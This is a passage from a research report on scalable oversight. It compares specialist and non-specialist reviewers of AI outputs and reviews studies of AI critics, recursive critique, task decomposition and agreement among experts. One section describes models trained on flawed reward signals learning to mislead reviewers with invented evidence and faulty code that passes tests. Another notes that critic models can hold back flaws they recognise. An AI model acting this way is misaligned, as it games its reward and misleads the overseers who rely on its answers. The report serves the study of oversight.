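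Reviewers found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time on their own and 45 per cent of the time when they saw eight AI-written criticisms. They also found something to criticise in 78 per cent of ordinary AI-written summaries with help, compared with 54 per cent without it.

The writers who had planted the flaws also judged whether the reviewers' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71 per cent of those from assisted reviewers and 73 per cent of those from unassisted ones, so the share of false alarms hardly changed. But assisted reviewers made more criticisms overall, with valid ones rising from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that false alarms rose from about 0.2 to 0.4.

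Anyone who can read the original text can check a criticism of a summary. Programming is a harder test because a reviewer may not understand the critic's claim. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into AI-written programs, then compared CriticGPT's reviews with those of other contractors. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

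CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. When contractors compared critiques of naturally occurring bugs, they preferred those by AI models to those by people 63 per cent of the time. Reviewers with CriticGPT's help wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone. They also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false claims, and they did not know which balance would be best for training.

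The human reviewers did worse than CriticGPT mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. According to McAleese and colleagues, the next most important reason was that they lacked domain knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. A developer might consider these reviewers specialists because they know the language well, but they are partly generalists when a program uses a library they don't know. Sorting outputs by profession or programming language may therefore be too coarse to ensure that the reviewer knows the relevant material.

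Critic models can also find problems outside the field they were trained in. McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings only 6 per cent of the time. This difference may be partly because the critic selected which answers people reviewed again, and because a critique can persuade a reviewer even when it is wrong.

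A critic may also leave out a flaw it could have reported. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could recognise a bad answer with how well they could explain what was wrong with it. The results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge they did not express in their critiques. A specialist may notice that an important objection is missing, but a generalist who depends on the critic for objections probably will not.

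### Critiques of critiques

If a reviewer cannot tell whether a criticism is right, a second critic can criticise the first. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, proposed that each further level of criticism is easier to judge than the one before. They compare this to a manager who assesses the reports of subordinates instead of examining every detail. Their procedure has the following levels:

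1. Two people or AI systems separately answer a question and explain their reasoning.
2. A first-level critic reads both answers, explains which reasoning is sound, and gives an answer of their own.
3. A second-level critic reads the two answers and two first-level critiques, then does the same.
4. A third-level critic reads all of this and two second-level critiques, then gives a final answer.

If both answers look wrong, a critic can reject them and give a third, whereas a debate judge has to pick a winner.

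Wen, Lou and colleagues first tested the procedure with people at every level. Their 32 participants had university degrees, and most worked full-time labelling data. Each task had 64 multiple-choice questions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a majority vote of five separate answers, which takes about as much work as producing one second-level critique and everything it depends on.

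| Task | Answer | First-level critique | Second-level critique | Vote of five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil-service reasoning | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 |

Accuracy rose at every level. A third level, which the team tried on two tasks, raised it to 67.2 per cent in English and 93.8 per cent in mathematics. Participants also became more confident and usually took less time.

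Much of the improvement, however, comes from using more people. Second-level critics scored 1.6 to 8.8 points higher than a simple vote of five answers, but only 0 to 4 points higher than a vote among first-level critics that took similar effort. A single question is worth 1.6 points in these tests, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment, AI models wrote the answers and the critiques, and people judged only the final level. The questions were too hard for most participants to answer alone. The table shows participants' accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows the accuracy of the AI model's own second-level critiques.

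| Subject and model | Alone | First level | Second level | Third level | AI at second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 | 50.8 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 | 64.1 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 64.8 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 68.0 |

The third level was less accurate than the second in three of the four cases, so adding levels did not keep making the task easier. People at the third level scored between 1 point below and 4 points above what they would have scored by simply accepting one of the AI model's second-level critiques, which they had just read. At the first two levels, people usually scored 5 to 9 points above the AI output they were judging.

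The team also left out every question that the model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. Oversight matters most on the questions a model always gets wrong, because both answers and all the critiques may contain the same mistake. Tests with AI judges suggest this problem could be serious. When both original answers were wrong, a critic based on the Qwen2.5 14B model found the right answer 1.1 per cent of the time, and one based on Gemma2 9B 13.6 per cent of the time. People may be better at rejecting both answers, but a generalist has little basis for doing so when every critique agrees.

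The experiments provide little evidence about specialised knowledge. Wen, Lou and colleagues removed the general-knowledge questions from the civil-service exam to test reasoning instead of recall. In the tests with people at every level, accuracy stayed lowest in English reading, where few participants had passed the exam that the questions came from. This may mean that extra levels of critique help people who reason carelessly more than people who lack the necessary knowledge.

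### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In all these experiments, the AI system stayed the same while people judged it. If developers train the system on people's verdicts, it may learn which mistakes people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about QuALITY stories and with programming problems. They trained small language models to score well on automatic stand-ins for human approval. Reviewers then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The reviewers had three minutes for each story question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

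Training the model led reviewers to approve more of its answers but barely improved the answers' accuracy. The table shows how often reviewers approved a wrong answer, in per cent. The two sets of story questions used different reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
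| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 29.6 | 47.9 |

After training, the models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the reviewers' tests. The programming reviewers were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Despite having some domain knowledge, they made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer reviewing them and wrote slightly more tests.

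Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the explanation in a later review of the code, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. In at least 86 per cent of cases, the model could not have worked out the right answer from what remained. The reward model did not see the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. The software had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

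Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model after fixing these faults and switching to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the tests with human reviewers. When they restored the missing-text faults but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy barely improved. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still did not return, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

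The original study still shows that a model trained on a poor measure of quality can become better at fooling people, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect. The faulty reward model may be the most informative part of the study for judging generalist overseers. It scored arguments about a text without access to that text, and a person who rates a technical argument without understanding the evidence is in a similar position.

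### Splitting up a malpractice case

Task decomposition might avoid this problem by giving each question to somebody who can answer it. The malpractice case from the start of this report shows what this would involve. Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache. The doctor diagnoses a migraine and sends her home without a brain scan. Two days later, a burst blood vessel in her brain leaves her partly paralysed. An AI system concludes that the doctor committed malpractice, and a developer wants to check whether it is right.

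In many countries the patient must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard, and thereby caused her injury. A simplified list of leaf questions, with invented answers, might look like this:

| Leaf question | Who answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the doctor owe her a duty of care? | Lawyer | Yes |
| Did the doctor order a scan? | Generalist, from the hospital notes | No |
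| Would any competent emergency doctor have sent her home without one? | Emergency doctor | No |
| Would a scan that day have shown the problem? | Radiologist | Very probably |
| Would treatment that day have prevented the paralysis? | Neurosurgeon | In 40 per cent of such patients |
| How likely must it be that the mistake caused the injury? | Lawyer | More likely than not |
| Did she sue in time? | Lawyer | Yes |

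Somebody now has to combine the answers. Most of them favour the patient, and the doctor clearly made a serious mistake. But prompt treatment would have had a 40 per cent chance of preventing the paralysis, and the law in this example requires more than 50. The claim for the paralysis therefore fails, and the AI system was wrong. The neurosurgeon does not know the legal threshold and the lawyer does not know the medical probability, so neither can find the error from their own answer.

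The person who combines the answers also has to decide whether they fit together. The neurosurgeon's figure may describe patients of all ages, while this patient was young and healthy and so more likely to recover. Some courts award compensation for losing a chance of recovery even when that chance was below 50 per cent, and nobody on the list was asked whether this rule applies. A generalist could compare 40 per cent with 50 per cent, but would probably not know to ask about this rule.

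Writing the questions also takes specialised knowledge. If the list had asked the emergency doctor "Would you have ordered a scan?", a yes would not have settled the legal point, because a careful doctor may do more than the law requires. So a lawyer has to help word the medical question, and a doctor has to check that it makes medical sense.

### How errors in the parts add up

Every leaf question is another opportunity for error. If a conclusion depends on ten leaf answers, and each is right 95 per cent of the time independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is

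0.95¹⁰ = 0.60.

For all ten answers to be right 95 per cent of the time, each would have to be right 99.5 per cent of the time. The least reliable answers matter most. A generalist who is right 95 per cent of the time on seven of the answers but only 70 per cent on three technical ones has a 24 per cent chance of getting all ten right.

When a judgment is decomposed, the effect of reviewers' mistakes on the verdict depends on how the answers combine. Suppose a claim is valid only if ten conditions all hold, and reviewers are right about each one 95 per cent of the time. They will accept a valid claim only 60 per cent of the time. If a claim fails exactly one condition, they will accept it only if they misjudge that condition and no other, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. Decomposition would then make the developer reject many good outputs but approve few bad ones. The opposite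 happens when any one of ten reasons is enough to support the conclusion, because a single mistaken yes leads to approval.

Asking several people each question reduces random errors. With ten leaf questions and people who are each right 95 per cent of the time, taking the majority answer of three people instead of one person's answer raises the chance that all ten results are right from 60 to 93 per cent, if their errors are independent. This takes 30 answers instead of 10, and it does not correct misconceptions that the voters share.

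### Tests of task decomposition

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied factored cognition, in which many people each work on a small part of a problem without seeing the whole. The approach depends on whether real tasks can be divided this way. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) described whether they can as an open question, citing Ought's work.

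Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tested decomposition by training a model to summarise whole novels, a task that divides easily. A person would need many hours to read a novel before judging a summary of it, so the team had a program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had a summary of the whole book. At each stage, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and the team used both to train the model.

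The people who judged the later stages read only the summaries from the previous stage. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. People could also trace a statement in the final summary back to the passage it came from.

The summaries were usually worse than those written by people, and matched them for only about 5 per cent of books. They often left out important details or missed the wider context. For example, the model's highest-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* listed events from the presidency but did not mention Obama's childhood, marriage or earlier career, all of which a human-written summary covered. Some information can disappear at each stage, and a reviewer who sees only the shorter texts cannot tell what is missing.

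The passages also depended on one another. A scene in the middle of a novel may make no sense to someone who has not read the beginning, so the team supplied summaries of the earlier parts with each passage. Specialists who answer isolated questions about a medical or legal case may need similar background, and providing it takes some of the time that decomposition was supposed to save.

Wu and colleagues note that a task can be hard to supervise because it takes too long or requires specialised knowledge. Their experiment addressed only the first difficulty. Anyone who reads well can judge the summary of a short passage from a novel, but cutting a pharmacology paper into short passages does not make each one understandable to a layperson.

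A 2026 study by Shi and colleagues was less encouraging. Online raters corrected fewer of one AI model's mistakes when another model had split the task and filled in some of the parts. The raters had to accept or correct those parts, so splitting the task gave them more chances to defer to the AI.

### Where reviewers still need domain knowledge

When a critic points out a flaw, the reviewer doesn't have to find it but still has to confirm it. Confirming that a program crashes on a certain input takes little knowledge, but to confirm that two drugs interact dangerously, the reviewer needs a reliable source or a pharmacologist. Even then, checking one named interaction takes less time than searching a whole treatment plan for problems.

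In recursive critique, most of the domain knowledge has to come from the critics. The final reviewer mainly compares their reasons, which a generalist may do well if one critic has made an obvious logical error. When the critics disagree about a technical fact, the reviewer needs to know the field or find someone who does. If the critics all make the same mistake, a generalist may not realise that anything needs checking.

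Decomposition spreads the need for domain knowledge across three steps, which are writing the questions, answering them and combining the answers. It could save the most specialist time on recurring tasks. A lawyer and a doctor could write one list of questions for cases of delayed diagnosis, with rules for combining the answers, and a developer could use the list and rules to check thousands of outputs. Generalists could then read the records and send only the medical and legal questions to specialists. The main risk is that the list omits the question that decides an unusual case, and the generalist handling it may not recognise that the case is unusual.

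## Specialists and non-specialists rating the same outputs

The most direct way to compare specialists and non-specialists as overseers is to have them rate the same outputs. In most studies that do this, neither group had help from an AI critic, an assistant or an opposing debater. These studies measure how well people judge on their own, and the gap between the groups might be smaller or larger with help.

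### Translations and deliberately flawed answers

Machine translation researchers often ranked systems by asking crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, to score the output. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to assess systems that crowdworkers had already ranked in a 2020 competition. The professionals saw each passage in context and marked every error by type and severity. Their ranking differed substantially from the crowdworkers', and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic scoring programs agreed more closely with the professionals than the crowdworkers did. The professionals also used a more detailed method, so their training may not explain the whole difference.

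In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether raters notice factual errors. They had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 everyday questions. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each of these types came in a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

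A group of 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs. Another 20 raters, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji call the second group experts but deliberately chose questions that need no specialised knowledge, so the experiment compares two kinds of generalist.

Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If answers A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the share of comparisons that A should win, counting a tie as half a win, is

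1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The table gives the ratings for four of the twelve kinds of answer.

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Raters with master's degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

According to the formula, crowdworkers would prefer a short correct answer to a short one with several major errors only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the better-educated raters. Crowdworkers would choose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one 58 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the better-educated raters. A reward model fitted to the crowdworkers' choices would score the long wrong answer about 0.3 higher than the short correct one, while a model fitted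 to the better-educated raters' choices would score it about 0.8 lower.

The better-educated raters judged few pairs, so their ratings are less certain. They also spent about two minutes on each pair, while the crowdworkers only had to wait 20 seconds before they could reply. Raters don't need medical training to doubt the value of ten cups of coffee, so the crowdworkers probably lacked attention or motivation more than knowledge. Wu and Aji also asked raters to score accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, but this did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations. A developer might get much better judgements from generalists by selecting them more carefully and giving them more time, but that would not show how they would handle errors that only a specialist can see.

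### Laypeople and physicians on medical advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, studied errors that take specialised knowledge to recognise. They collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had a language model answer them. Four practising physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these ratings, the researchers classed 56 per cent of the AI answers as highly accurate and 44 per cent as less accurate.

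Laypeople then saw a random mixture of doctors' answers, highly accurate AI answers and less accurate AI answers. In one experiment, 98 people tried to tell which answers came from a doctor. They were right between 50 and 53 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Their confidence averaged about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In a second experiment, 96 laypeople rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They considered the highly accurate AI answers more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. They may have had some sense of which AI answers were better, but many said they would follow potentially harmful advice.

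Length does not explain these ratings, since the three kinds of answer were similar in length and reading difficulty. But participants in the first experiment found the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, rating their clarity at about 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.3. They may have assumed that answers they could follow easily were reliable.

The groups of answers in this study were less distinct than their names suggest. An answer counted as less accurate if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have been acceptable. The physicians graded only the AI answers, and the doctors' answers on the website varied in quality. One about taping an athlete's fingers was full of typing errors and hard to follow. Laypeople who rated a doubtful AI answer as highly as a doctor's hurried reply were not always making a mistake. Even so,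 a developer could not rely on laypeople to decide which medical answers are safe to release.

### Dietitians, psychologists and the public

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, gave specialists and laypeople the same task. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each chose the better of two answers to 25 questions from their own field, one answer by GPT-4o and one by the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Ten laypeople per field and an AI judge, GPT-4, compared the same pairs of answers.

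The laypeople agreed with the AI judge 80 per cent of the time in both fields, compared with 64 per cent for the dietitians and 60 per cent for the psychologists. Szymanski and colleagues suggest the gap arises because developers train such models mainly on laypeople's preferences. If so, an AI judge may repeat a generalist's mistakes instead of correcting them.

The published results do not include how often laypeople agreed with the specialists, but the other figures limit the possible range. When there are only two options, a layperson and a dietitian disagree whenever exactly one of them disagrees with the AI judge. Dietitians disagreed with the judge 36 per cent of the time and laypeople 20 per cent, so the two groups must have disagreed with each other between 16 and 56 per cent of the time and agreed between 44 and 84 per cent.

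Dietitians agreed with one another 75 per cent of the time, which falls within that range, so a layperson may have matched a dietitian's choice as often as another dietitian did. The study shows that the two groups had different preferences overall, but it does not show that laypeople chose badly.

The specialists' written reasons show more clearly what they contributed. One dietitian rejected a misleading claim that carbohydrates alone increase a health risk. Another objected that an answer did not stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it suggested a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. The AI judge often overlooked such problems and praised answers for following instructions or including more detail. Szymanski and colleagues did not analyse laypeople's reasons in the same way, so it is unclear how many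 of these faults the laypeople noticed.

### Trained writers and ordinary readers

Trained and untrained readers can differ consistently in how they judge creative writing, even though there are no correct answers to check their judgments against. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had both groups compare passages in the style of well-known authors. The readers did not know which passages were by trained writers and which were by AI systems.

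When the AI model worked only from instructions and examples, readers trained in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers' verdicts were mixed. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on the complete works of individual authors, the trained readers preferred the AI passages, and ordinary readers also shifted toward them.

Specialists were thus better at noticing the first system's weaknesses, but the gap between the groups depended on which system they were judging. A developer who measures this gap would have to measure it again for each new model, because a newer model may no longer make the mistakes that only specialists noticed, or it may make new ones.

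### Answering questions and judging answers

People often cite GPQA to show how little a clever outsider can do in an unfamiliar field. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) commissioned its graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had a doctorate in the relevant field, or were studying for one, answered 65 per cent correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34 per cent correctly, although they could use the web freely and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. Guessing would have given them 25 per cent.

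The outsiders were specialists in other fields, so they resemble the best generalists a developer could hope to hire. Their general ability and research skills made up for very little of the domain knowledge they lacked. But Rein and colleagues wanted questions that outsiders could not answer and rewarded the question writers for producing them, so the difference is probably larger than it would be on ordinary technical questions.

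GPQA also measures how well people answer questions, not how well they evaluate someone else's answers. A reviewer who sees an answer and its reasoning may find a contradiction without being able to solve the problem, but may also accept a wrong answer because the reasoning sounds convincing. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which comes closer to testing evaluation, non-experts were no more accurate than the AI system whose answers they checked.

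### How often physicians agree

Specialists are a useful standard only to the extent that they agree for good reasons. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical AI systems, includes physicians' verdicts on whether an AI answer meets a given criterion, such as one about when to refer someone for emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases.

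Agreement on 77.5 per cent of cases sounds high, but physicians said that the criterion was met 77 per cent of the time. Two people who said yes that often at random would agree on

0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65,

or 65 per cent of cases. The physicians' agreement is only a little over a third of the way from that level to perfect agreement. HealthBench's own analysis, which calculates agreement differently, puts it between 55 and 75 per cent.

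The disagreement did not come from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, and removing seven outliers' votes lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for another 15.8 per cent, and Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8 per cent to individual cases. This remainder includes real differences in quality between answers as well as disagreements about the same answer, so only part of it is disagreement.

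Physicians were no more likely to agree when they judged cases in their own specialty. This is only weak evidence that sending heart questions to a cardiologist gains little over sending them to any doctor. The data did not include the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred them from the cases each physician had received, and a typical physician's cases were spread over many specialties. Agreement also does not measure accuracy, since two cardiologists might agree no more often than two general practitioners and still be right more often.

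The wording of the cases had a clearer effect. Physicians' odds of disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked important information. Real uncertainty in medical knowledge made no measurable difference. Developers can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by giving physicians more information, although missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

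Physicians also disagree outside AI evaluation. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3 per cent concordance overall and 48 per cent on a difficult borderline category. They also cite research on "case specificity", the finding that a doctor's performance on one case does not predict performance on the next. This is a problem for the idea of "superjudges" whose skill carries over between fields, since medical skill may not carry over reliably even between cases.

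Non-specialists also disagree with one another. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) had 468 online workers assess whether 900 AI answers supported the user's ability to make their own decisions. Each worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the workers and an AI judge differed, the researchers tended to side with the AI judge and suggested that the workers may have had too little domain knowledge or time. The study had no specialist group with which to test this explanation.

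### Judging research proposals

Specialists agree even less when they have to predict which idea will turn out well. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to judge proposals for experiments in their field. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had written 135 proposals in response to 45 research problems. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

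Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion. Before the discussions, the preferences matched 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after a discussion.

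In Baig and colleagues' study, agreement improved after discussion only among strongly confident preferences, which made up 65 of the 353 post-discussion comparisons. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49 per cent. Talking to a colleague may have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were well founded more than it changed those opinions. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others had simpler causes, such as one researcher misreading the proposal.

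For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time. They usually had to compare one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second, which probably understates agreement slightly because people use a five-point scale differently. Among the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

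The table compares the agreement rates in per cent. The last column gives the rate expected from chance.

| Specialists and task | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians choosing between two answers | 75 | 50 |
| Psychologists choosing between two answers | 72 | 50 |
| Physicians judging whether an answer meets a criterion | 77.5 | 65 |
| Safety researchers, before discussion | 53 | 50 |
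| Safety researchers, selected pairs after discussion | 77 | 50 |

The 77 per cent figure is for pairs that at least one researcher found easy. A developer who asks a single safety researcher to choose between two arbitrary proposals should expect a result closer to 53 per cent. Developers who hire specialists for this kind of judgement still need several opinions and a record of each person's confidence.

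### What agreement implies about accuracy

Two specialists can disagree often even if both are fairly accurate. Suppose each picks the right one of two answers with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement was 73 per cent for the dietitians and psychologists together. Under these assumptions, each specialist would be right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of three would be right 93 per cent. The 53 per cent agreement among safety researchers implies an accuracy of only about 62 per cent.

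The same reasoning changes how to read comparisons with non-specialists. A perfect reviewer would match one of these dietitians or psychologists only 84 per cent of the time, because the specialist would be wrong in the other cases. A reviewer who is right 70 per cent of the time would match the specialist in

0.70 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.16 = 0.64,

or 64 per cent of cases. Comparing non-specialists with a single specialist therefore makes them look worse than they are.

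Shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy, so the 84 per cent is an upper estimate unless the specialists' errors tend to fall on different questions.

### Local clinicians in Rwanda

Domain knowledge includes knowledge of a place and its people. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied about 3,000 answers to 524 medical questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five AI models and local clinicians had written the answers. Six other Rwandan clinicians, all general practitioners with three to five years of experience, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm and demographic bias. Five AI judges also rated them.

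The clinicians thought some answers might show demographic bias, meaning unfair treatment based on characteristics such as age, gender or ethnicity, but the AI judges almost always gave a perfect score on this criterion. The best AI judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched the clinicians' ratings on only four of the eleven criteria. Combining several AI judges raised this to five at most, and no combination fixed the problem with the bias ratings.

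The clinicians may have noticed bias because of their medical training, their knowledge of Rwanda, or both. The study had no Rwandan laypeople or foreign physicians whose ratings could have helped show which. The AI judges also did not fail in the same way on a related criterion, whether the answer took account of local conditions. Still, the result suggests that a developer should not define a specialist only by profession, because a physician who has never worked in Rwanda may lack the local knowledge needed to judge some of these answers.

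Williams and colleagues paid clinicians $9.17 for each answer they evaluated, while the most expensive AI judge cost about $0.12. At those prices, reviewing 10,000 answers would cost about $91,700 with clinicians and $1,200 with the AI judge. The expense would be easier to justify if the developer used clinicians mainly for criteria on which the AI judges failed.

The clinicians also disagreed with one another. They had to discuss any two scores more than one point apart, and the researchers dropped the few cases the clinicians could not resolve. Even so, agreement between two clinicians averaged only 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judges agreed with one another more, at 0.53. That does not make them more accurate, because they all failed to find any bias, which also counts as agreement.

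### How knowing the source affects experts

Specialists may apply their knowledge differently when they know that a judgement came from an AI system. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's work. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Half of the teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and the rest saw work with only one, which deserved 2, so the suggested mark was always wrong. The researchers told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had suggested it.

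When the suggested mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave a final mark that was 1.4 points away from the right one on average, compared with 1.6 points for teachers who thought it came from an AI system. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the suggested mark was too high, the label made no significant difference.

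The teachers therefore deferred more to an AI system than to a colleague, but only when the AI was too strict. The effect seemed strongest among teachers who were under 51, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Developers might otherwise have considered such people especially good overseers of AI.

Finding the right mark took no specialised knowledge, because anyone could have counted the correct answers on the checklist. The remaining errors came from teachers' reluctance to depart from the suggested mark, which was considerable even when they believed a colleague had suggested it. In harder cases, experts might defer more because they are unsure, or less because they have to think the case through themselves.

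Other studies found a preference for human work. In the Rwandan study, clinicians' odds of giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as high for other clinicians' answers as for AI answers. Williams and colleagues describe this as a bias, but the human answers may have suited local practice better. Shekar and colleagues found that physicians rated AI answers more highly when they did not know the source. Laypeople trusted highly accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had provided them.

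An overseer usually knows that the output came from an AI system, so a developer cannot always remove the influence of that knowledge. The developer can more easily hide an AI judge's opinion until the human reviewer has recorded a verdict. This would prevent the kind of deference that Goulas and colleagues found, in which teachers started from someone else's mark instead of forming their own.

### Expert opinion as the truth

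Several of these studies use specialists' opinions to define the right answer. Shekar and colleagues had four physicians decide which AI answers were accurate. Williams and colleagues compared the AI judges with the clinicians' agreed scores, and Baig and colleagues treated a confident researcher's choice as correct. A non-specialist who disagrees with the specialists therefore counts as wrong, even if the specialists are mistaken. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that an AI judge might differ from the clinicians because its rating is more accurate.

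Other studies have an independent standard. Wu and Aji knew which answers contained errors because they had asked GPT-4 to insert them and then checked the results. Goulas and colleagues knew the right mark from the checklist, but neither task required specialised knowledge. GPQA has difficult questions and an answer key, but it tests answering questions rather than evaluating answers, and experts in the right field still got about a third of the questions wrong.

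A better comparison would use technical outputs whose errors can be identified without relying on anyone's opinion. A researcher could insert a known bug into a program, or use medical cases in which a later test revealed the diagnosis. Specialists and generalists would then review the same outputs, with and without AI help. None of the comparisons above did this, covered law or code, or tested the same people in several unrelated fields.

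### Which qualities need a specialist

Non-specialists have an advantage in judging how an answer affects people like them. They can report whether they understood an explanation, whether its tone put them off and whether it helped with their problem. If most patients cannot follow a doctor's answer, it is unclear even if the doctor thinks otherwise. The laypeople in the study by Shekar and colleagues gave useful information when they said the AI answers were easier to understand, but they were wrong to treat doubtful answers as trustworthy.

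Accuracy is harder for non-specialists to judge because a false statement can be as clear as a true one. Omissions may be harder still, because a missing warning leaves the reader with no claim to look up. The dietitian who wanted an answer to explain the dangers of a ketogenic diet knew what a good answer should contain. Non-specialists have the same difficulty with professional standards. A layperson may welcome an answer that names a likely mental illness, whereas a psychologist knows why nobody should diagnose one from a few vague symptoms.

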